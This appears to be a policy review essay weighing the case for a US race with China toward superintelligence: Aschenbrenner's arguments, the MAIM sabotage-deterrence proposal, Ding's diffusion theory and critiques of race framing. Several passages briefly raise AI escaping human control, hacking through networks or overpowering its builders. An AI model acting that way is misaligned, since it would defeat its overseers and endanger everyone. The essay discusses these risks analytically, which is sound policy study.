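*The Free World Must Prevail* argues that an AI treaty would be as fragile as total nuclear disarmament, because a head start of a few months might be enough to win. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If both had agreed to disarm completely, a side that secretly kept ten bombs could have dictated terms to the other.

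He wants the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down when safety requires it. A country two years ahead could spend six months checking that its systems were safe and still be 18 months ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. Once an American victory was certain, he would have the United States offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

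Pentagon officials made a simpler version of the argument in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to be improved more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. According to Népszava, Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, responded that this was a race the United States could not lose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's work on AI, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" on 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States.

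But many critics want both countries to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause. Stanley's phrase fits Sanders' bill better than it fits that proposal, since Congress cannot bind laboratories in Beijing. A country that won the race could also be harmed by its own AI systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that a system that escapes control and hacks its way through networks is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to anyone else.

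Supporters of racing can reply that a joint pause is worthless unless each side can check that the other is keeping to it. The case for racing therefore depends on whether Chinese developers would continue at full speed if American ones slowed down, and whether inspectors could catch them. Aschenbrenner was less sure about the first point than his conclusion suggests, since in 2024 he thought the Chinese government probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI.

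### A decisive advantage

The urgency comes from the claim that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, meaning it could defeat its rivals without serious losses. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

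He expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, or more than ten years of progress into each calendar year. A lead of two or three years would then be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. If AI does not speed up military research that much, a two-year lead means having equipment only about two years newer, and armies have often fought well with equipment a little older than the enemy's.

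Such an advantage would probably appear first in cyber operations, because a state that trained a superhuman hacker could run thousands of copies almost at once, while a drone swarm would have to be built in factories. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes an early example. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, has been testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software. It uses the model to check American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos to unilateral disarmament. But the NSA was still testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, so the evidence suggests that it is a useful weapon but does not yet show that it is decisive.

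Aschenbrenner goes much further and thinks superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. If the victim had 300 missiles and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5 per cent. Interceptors would improve those odds, but a rival that saw the factories being built might attack before the interceptors were ready. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives for first strikes would be tremendous.

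The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* objects that armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle, so a lead of a few months in the models means little. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that superintelligence would speed up this process too, and that hacking requires little of it. The value of a lead therefore depends on how quickly a state could turn AI-generated research into working weapons, which nobody has measured. Physical tests, factories and training could all slow that conversion, even if the research itself were very fast.

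### Which political system leads

If one state could gain that much power, its political system would matter to everyone. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that a ruler with perfectly obedient robots and AI that checked every citizen for disloyalty could stay in power indefinitely. He says he favours democracy partly because he does not know which values are right, and democracies can correct their mistakes, a chance that would be lost under a dictatorship nobody could remove.

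*What Does Winning Look Like?*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private successor to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, describes a defeat in which China captures the profits of the next wave of technology and authoritarianism becomes the dominant ideology. *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny*, by Shyam Sankar, includes a warning that China could "conquer us without fighting" by pulling ahead in science. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, so he has a commercial as well as a political interest in that conclusion.

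The same machines could also free an American government from needing its own citizens' cooperation. To prevent this, Aschenbrenner relies on courts, Congress and generals who would refuse illegal orders, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But robots that never disobey would remove the check that generals provide, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship.

He could fairly reply that the alternative is worse, because the head of a private company with superintelligence would not answer to voters at all. But it is still unclear whether courts and legislatures could restrain a government that no longer needed many people to cooperate with it. There is little historical evidence to go on, since every government so far has needed that cooperation.

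### Secrets that companies cannot keep

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A spy who copies the file gets the result of years of work for almost nothing, so a country that cannot guard its models may be paying to develop its rival's. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies cannot protect their models from an intelligence service that makes stealing them a top priority, so the state has to step in.

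Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI even if a private company made a crash effort to protect them. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the odds below 10 per cent. Governments can vet employees thoroughly, imprison people who leak, and guard data centres like military bases. Aschenbrenner tells those who worry that this would slow research that it is better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to work at full speed and lose everything. But one company cannot easily accept the slowdown alone, because its competitors would overtake it.

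The premise about weak security is plausible. Researchers at the think tank RAND created a scale on which level 1 protects against amateurs and level 5 against a leading state's highest-priority operations. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 or approaching level 3. Labs do not publish their ratings, so this is an informed guess. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a similar estimate and adds that level 5 could take five years of research and development. It proposes a partnership in which the state would give companies expertise and money without taking them over.

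But guarding the weights does not stop knowledge from spreading in other ways. RAND researchers found that the know-how behind AI models is far harder to contain than weights because it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can learn from publicly released models without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A government could prevent this by keeping its best models off the market, but it would lose the customers who help pay for them.

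Events since 2024 also count against Aschenbrenner's belief that a few American labs would pull far ahead if they kept their secrets. OpenAI did not publish its method for training o1. Four months after the first version appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its own training method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek needed stolen weights.

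A state project could leak too. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for a national project, warns that China could use existing supply chains to sabotage the project's data centres, and that moving those chains to America would take years.

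Supporters can answer that even imperfect security delays rivals, as the Soviet Union needed four years to build its bomb. The comparison favours their case, because Soviet engineers had to produce plutonium, while someone who steals a model needs only enough computers to run it. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises the possibility, without claiming that it is likely, that both sides might race harder if rivals cannot steal the winner's model, because winning becomes more valuable and losing more frightening. The case for state control depends on how much of the American lead lies in files that guards can protect, rather than in know-how and released products.

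### The cost of being late

Soldiers with worse equipment tend to die in larger numbers, so if AI makes equipment better, adopting it sooner will save lives. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and it is the easiest one to explain to voters. In the Fox News opinion piece *Pentagon's AI battle*, a writer who spent decades at the Pentagon cites reports that AI guidance makes drones far more accurate, and concludes that no company should have a veto over how America defends itself. He also insists on keeping a human in control of decisions to kill.

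The Gulf War is weaker evidence for this than Aschenbrenner's figures suggest. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone could not explain the coalition's low losses. Iraqi troops had made serious mistakes, such as placing tanks behind piles of sand that gave little protection, and these mistakes left them badly exposed to advanced weapons. A more skilful army with the same equipment would have done better.

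Haste can also kill people. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, in Operation Epic Fury, and they warn about the risks of dismantling older arrangements to make room for AI. A system that speeds up targeting can also produce bad targets faster. Supporters of rapid adoption can fairly respond that more accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders. Whether AI reduces deaths overall then depends partly on how many more strikes commanders order once each strike becomes cheaper and safer for their own side.

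Even if the answer favours AI, it is a reason to quickly adopt tools that already work. An army can fit better guidance to its drones this year without a trillion-dollar project to build AGI.

### A state-run project or faster companies

People who find these arguments convincing disagree about who should build the technology. Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge, though he doubts it would literally nationalise the labs. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government. He doesn't trust startups to decide during a crisis whether to delay a training run for safety, but he admits that a government project might not be competent to decide either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a project under direct government control and identifies seven features that would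 reduce its risks.

The Trump administration has mostly chosen to speed up private AI development while giving the military access. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, described a contest for global dominance and listed more than 90 federal actions. It proposed to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and bring AI into the Pentagon. It also proposed agreements to give the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The plan encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although Aschenbrenner had warned that open-sourcing superintelligence would hand it to China.

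In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors and build high-security computing facilities. They must also create a reserve of outside experts. These measures would address some of Aschenbrenner's security worries, but the companies would still develop the models.

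The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) followed in August. Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) notes that it is the first document with that title since 1995. The strategy makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for the battlefield. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) points out that the White House wants "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. Officials who expected superintelligence to make every submarine easy to find would be unlikely to set a lower goal for AI than for submarines. The White House also acknowledges significant uncertainty about when some fast-moving technologies will affect national security, and what the effects will be.

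Under the strategy, agency funding is meant to "complement rather than compete with private sector investment", as MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* reports. That is close to the opposite of a state-run project. Open-weight AI, which the Action Plan had encouraged, is not on the strategy's list of critical technologies, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

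Stanley's September speech fits the same approach. He wanted to "harness" American labs' commercial dominance for the Pentagon's purposes, and he said up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. About 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform was introduced.

This approach leaves the Pentagon dependent on companies that may refuse its terms. Anthropic would not supply the military unless it promised not to use the technology for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, according to Hindustan Times, and the NSA kept testing Mythos throughout. A state-run project could avoid such disputes,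 but the government would first have to recruit people who can build these models, most of whom work for the companies.

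## The case for competing without a crash programme

Some strategists want AI near the top of the state's agenda but oppose a single giant push for superintelligence. Some of them worry that even if a government could recruit the people it needed for a state-run AGI project, its rivals might not let it finish. Others think the push puts money in the wrong place. They argue that countries usually gain power from a new technology by using it widely, and that who invents it matters much less.

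### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan of the first sort is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. None of the three is a natural opponent of military AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. That January, the company had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

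*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts much of what Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness*, including the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate all the others. It disagrees with him about what the other states would do while one state was building it. If the United States started such a project first and kept control of the system, China would be at its mercy. If the Americans lost control, the system may harm China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and American promises of good behaviour would not reassure them much, because nobody could enforce them afterwards.

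Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds. Its actions would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, escalate to strikes on power plants and data centres.

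A crash programme would be an unusually good target for a rival to attack. The original Manhattan Project was out of reach of German and Japanese bombers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a modern version would need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Merging the leading labs into one national project, funded by Congress to win the race, would also remove any doubt about its purpose. A rival would then have less reason to hesitate before attacking it than before attacking a company that sells chatbots.

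States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These precedents show that governments will take such risks, but China and the United States could each answer sabotage with a nuclear strike on the saboteur's cities, which none of the three earlier targets could have done.

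Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff will arise by default, and they want governments to make it safer. Each side would tell the other which AI projects it considers intolerable and how it would respond, step by step. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps with help from AI, would eventually check that neither side was secretly preparing a bid for dominance. Work on ordinary commercial AI would continue.

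### Terrorists, chips and drones

The other two parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* deal with threats that deterrence cannot handle. A terrorist group has no data centres to threaten. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and killed nobody, because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. An AI model with the knowledge of an expert virologist might have caught the mistake.

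Hendrycks and colleagues would keep such help away from terrorists and rogue states by having governments track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, somewhat as they do with uranium. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) finds the same idea of controlling a scarce input in several other proposals. She also relays the objection that such controls would let a club of advanced states decide what everyone else may have.

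*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States compete by making more advanced chips at home, since a war over Taiwan could cut off the main supply. It also recommends a secure supply of drones, faster adoption of AI in the armed forces, easier immigration for AI researchers, and legal rules for AI agents. A government could spend a great deal on these measures without trying to build superintelligence before everyone else.

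They reject a moratorium because they doubt anyone could verify or enforce it, and a hands-off policy because it would leave dangerous models available to anyone.

### Whether the threat would hold

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development gives no equally clear signal. A state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. It might also hide its work or spread it across many sites.

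Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy rather than assisting people. They add that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies.

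David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so those projections can't settle the matter. A recursion would also be hard to detect from outside, because satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling towers but can't show whether people still direct the research inside. A rival would need spies or inspectors to know that, and might attack too early if it had neither.

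Sabotage might also fail because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, engineers can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere. For the near future, Hendrycks and Khoja make the stronger argument. They describe security at most labs as remarkably lax and the supply chains for AI hardware as fragile, and protecting both would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defended the strategy suggested that stealing a model's weights would also count as sabotage, since this would shrink the leader's advantage.

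Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a subtler problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it has little reason to give in. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop it nine times out of ten. Carrying on is worth an average of 10 minus the cost of 5, or 5, while stopping at the outset is worth nothing. In this example, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time or does enough further damage. If each successful attack also did 10 units' worth of harm to the rest of the country, carrying on would be worth minus 4. But the extra harm would also make retaliation more likely.

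Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state that will not stop. That state would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a fair answer, but it is a weaker claim than the word "assured" suggests.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that clear warnings and regular talks would reduce them. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might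 choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Their reply is convincing about the general danger, but less so about their advice not to harden AI projects too heavily, which would deliberately leave those projects open to attack.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put rough numbers on the argument. Each estimate below assumes that the claims above it are true.

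| Claim | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Even superintelligence might not disable every nuclear weapon |
| China will then use sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation |
| The United States will back down to avoid a world war | 60% | American hawks may see negotiation as weakness |

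Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. But the case against a crash programme does not depend on MAIM becoming a stable system. Delaney's first two estimates alone imply a 42 per cent chance that China would sabotage the American project, and anyone planning such a project should take that seriously, even if they expect the United States to fight on.

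The strategy also conflicts with the racers' advice on security. Aschenbrenner wants the state to protect AI models from the best foreign spies. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to a race should not pursue the highest level of security, because rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking have less need to bomb it. In principle, a lab could still keep its models from terrorists, since security that fails against Chinese intelligence can be enough to stop criminals. But an American president would find it hard to explain to voters why security should be limited in this way.

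China's government might also find the plan hard to accept. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in TIME, supporters of MAIM presented it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. According to one explanation that Hatz recounts, the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in American dominance. A deterrence scheme that Americans describe as a way to keep their lead could fail for the same reason.

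Several researchers at RAND want stability without the threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and draws on developments that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. A country whose missile submarines could survive a surprise attack, for example, had less reason to fire first in a crisis. By the same reasoning, a country that could withstand a rival's AGI would have less reason to panic when the rival got close. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on both sides staying vulnerable.

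In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues on economic grounds that states should count the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. He thinks a country that isn't the first to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it manages those costs better.

### Power through widespread use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further and doubts that a sprint to develop AI matters very much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to whichever country spreads them through the most parts of its economy. He argues against the common view that countries rise by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits.

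If the best AI model raises a firm's output by 10 per cent, but only a tenth of a country's economy uses it, the country's output rises by 1 per cent. A rival whose model raises output by only 8 per cent, but is used in half of its economy, gains 4 per cent.

The technology spreads slowly because other things have to change with it. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved little energy. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. That took new machine tools and many engineers who knew how to use them. Ding therefore pays less attention to star inventors than to the supply of competent, ordinary engineers.

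Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions in his book. In the first, he gives less credit to Britain's cotton mills than to the spread of machinery across many trades, which depended on a large pool of skilled mechanics. France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the chemical industry, yet the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American factories and to colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. It didn't because, Ding argues, the United States used computers in more of its economy, with the help of its university computer science departments.

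Three cases cannot rule out other explanations. The United States also had a continent's worth of resources and customers, and Japan's property market collapsed in the early 1990s. Still, Germany and Japan weaken the claim that leading the most exciting industry is enough.

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the theory to armed forces, using electricity as the main case. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but electricity took decades to spread through armies and navies. It arrived as many separate improvements, including searchlights, radio, submarine propulsion and gun aiming. It also made factories more productive, so they could turn out more weapons of every kind.

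Russia shows why being first with one application may not help much. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for the military to take full advantage of electricity. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Russia was also poorer and less stable than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe looked at its ability to keep pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology. If general backwardness explained everything, Russia should have struggled as much with submarines as with electricity.

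If they are right, an army's AI depends heavily on the civilian economy around it. A government that accepted this would pay for:

- **Skills:** courses at ordinary universities and technical colleges for people who will install and adapt AI, including officers and military technicians
- **Adoption:** advice and grants for small firms, and money for military units to reorganise their work around tools they already have
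- **Testing:** public laboratories and common standards, so that a hospital or a battalion can tell whether a model is reliable enough for its purposes
- **Infrastructure:** electricity, networks and computing power that universities and smaller companies can afford

People who favour competing without a crash programme would be wary of a DX rating for AI, because it might delay orders from a cloud company that rents computing power to hundreds of civilian firms.

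Critics can object that AI will spread much faster than electricity did. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) includes an estimate that effective diffusion would take decades if AI followed earlier general-purpose technologies, but it predates ChatGPT. Software doesn't require factories to be rewired, and people at the Pentagon adopted GenAI.mil quickly. But logging in to a chatbot may be only a first step, like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor without reorganising the work.

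The harder problem for Ding is that none of the historical technologies he studied could do an engineer's job. If AI could redesign the factory and retrain the staff, a shortage of engineers would no longer slow its adoption. His theory also does not rule out a narrow, decisive weapon like the atomic bomb, which changed the balance of power without spreading through the economy. His argument is therefore weaker if a few laboratories can turn AI into a superweapon than if it remains a tool that organisations must learn to use.

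### Between racing and rejecting the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They argue that a race needs a finish line, which for AGI would be an advantage large enough to control everyone else, and remark that "there is no GDP race". By that definition Ding is not a racer, because he sees no single point at which a country has won. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could gain such an advantage, but they want to stop any state from gaining it alone.

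The two positions are therefore hard to reconcile. If Ding is right that military advantage builds slowly, China has little reason to attack an American data centre over one model. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a country with excellent technical colleges could still lose everything to a rival with more capable AI. But neither position supports the Manhattan Project for AGI that the US-China Commission wanted, and both favour spending on AI that would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

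People who reject the race framing share some of these conclusions. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. Ding would agree, but he still treats AI as a source of national power and wants governments to compete for it more intelligently. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want the United States to stay ahead in chips and drones while holding back from a bid for superintelligence.

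Both camps are willing to use force. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. He and Hendrycks could agree to threaten the same data centre, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky would do so to stop everyone from developing more capable AI, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors would let development continue as long as no state tried to use it to dominate the rest.

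## The case against race framing

Yudkowsky's support for airstrikes is extreme even among people who reject the race framing. Most of them want governments to stop describing AI as a contest that one state will win, and to negotiate with rivals over the most dangerous forms of AI. They include philosophers, lawyers, safety engineers and defence analysts. Some think superintelligence could end humanity, while others regard that fear as a distraction. They make several independent arguments against the race framing.

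### Talk that could start a race

A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, and the rival then joins in, even if the original belief was false. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at the University of Cambridge, described this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought race language could do harm even if nobody was racing, because people who think they are in a race have little patience for anything that might slow them down. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, warns that developers then treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and stop talking to other research groups.

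Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he identifies American companies as the ones racing and contrasts their pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing now, but they think it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

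These claims are in some tension. Americans have talked about an AI contest with China since at least 2018, and if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China still isn't racing to AGI, that talk has not yet started a race. He could answer that the most alarming version, about superintelligence and permanent dominance, became common in Washington only around 2024. That is plausible, but it makes his argument a warning about the future, with little evidence so far. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks two barely controlled races are already under way, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. If he is right, it is too late to prevent either by changing how people talk about AI.

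### What counts as an arms race

Heather Roff, in *The Frame Problem* (2019), and Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), objected to the phrase "arms race". Political scientists generally reserve it for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Scharre applied that test to AI, citing an estimate that the Pentagon spent about 5 billion dollars on AI research in 2020, less than 1 per cent of its budget. For 2026 the Pentagon requested 13.4 billion dollars for autonomous systems, still under 2 per cent of the total. The two figures cover different things, so they don't give a growth rate.

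Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI is a "decision support or automation function" and not itself a weapon. The British Admiralty could work out how many more battleships it needed, but a minister told that the country is behind in AI has no such target, so no amount of spending is obviously enough.

The argument applies less widely than it first appears to. Armed drones that choose their own targets are weapons, and states could enter a traditional arms race to build them. Scharre also thought the danger would remain even if the label were corrected. He warned that armed forces afraid of falling behind might field AI before testing it properly, even at modest levels of spending.

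### The Regulation Sacrifice

Other critics focus more on how people use the metaphor than on whether it is accurate. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief think each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so the appeal to China does not always work.

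Abiri grants that security matters and asks whether deregulation provides it. He identifies three promises and thinks all of them are false:

- **A lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up its safeguards for an advantage that might be gone within a year.
- **Faster innovation.** Companies invest more readily when they know the rules, and uncertainty about who is liable for accidents can paralyse them.
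- **Greater security.** Unregulated AI would help foreign propagandists first and makers of biological weapons later. Eventually, developers in a hurry would release AGI that they could not control.

When each country removes its safeguards because the others have, nobody gets ahead and everyone is less safe. Abiri's title compares this to the mutual vulnerability of the nuclear powers.

His second reply is the least convincing. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which he credits with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but subsidies also helped both companies a great deal. The other two replies are also in tension. If Chinese developers can match American models within months, American law cannot keep a dangerous capability from becoming available for long, because a Chinese company could publish a model that has it. Domestic rules would delay this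 for a while, and governments would have to use that time to reach an agreement with China.

### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worry about the standards engineers use to decide whether a system is safe. They hold up Chauncey Starr as an example. Starr helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb as part of the Manhattan Project and later worked on commercial nuclear power. He proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a risk of no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level they already accept in daily life, and wanted designers to aim for a much lower risk. He did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and he thought Truman was right to use the bomb.

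Starr also asked who should set such limits. One person disabled for a year loses as many days in total as 365 people disabled for a day each. Most of us think the first case is worse, but Starr noted that armies and autocracies tend to count the total. He therefore wanted engineers to measure risks and a democratic process to decide which were acceptable.

No government has set an equivalent limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead, and that they use a supposed race with China to justify higher risks. They call this "safety revisionism". In older fields, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have borrowed the phrase for much looser claims. For instance, a chatbot may refuse nearly every harmful request in a test, but an artillery officer cannot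 use that result to estimate how often it will mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. Hegseth's claim that slowness is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" is the kind of judgment Starr would have left to elected representatives.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in less predictable ways than people do. This is harder to defend, since a commander who must choose between software and an exhausted analyst will compare the two, and a fixed limit that excluded the better one would lead to more deaths. But the commander can compare them only if someone has measured the software's errors in the job it will do, which the looser kind of safety case does not require.

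They also list "existential" risks from AI among the speculative claims that distort these standards. Rendall and colleagues think the best reason not to race is that AI might escape human control.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should conclude that the race is self-defeating. The argument has six steps:

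1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
2. Governments know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the project before it was finished.
4. AI would have to improve very suddenly to give one state such an advantage, because rivals would copy or interrupt a gradual lead. Sudden improvement would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it.
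5. If the builders did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one.
6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to.

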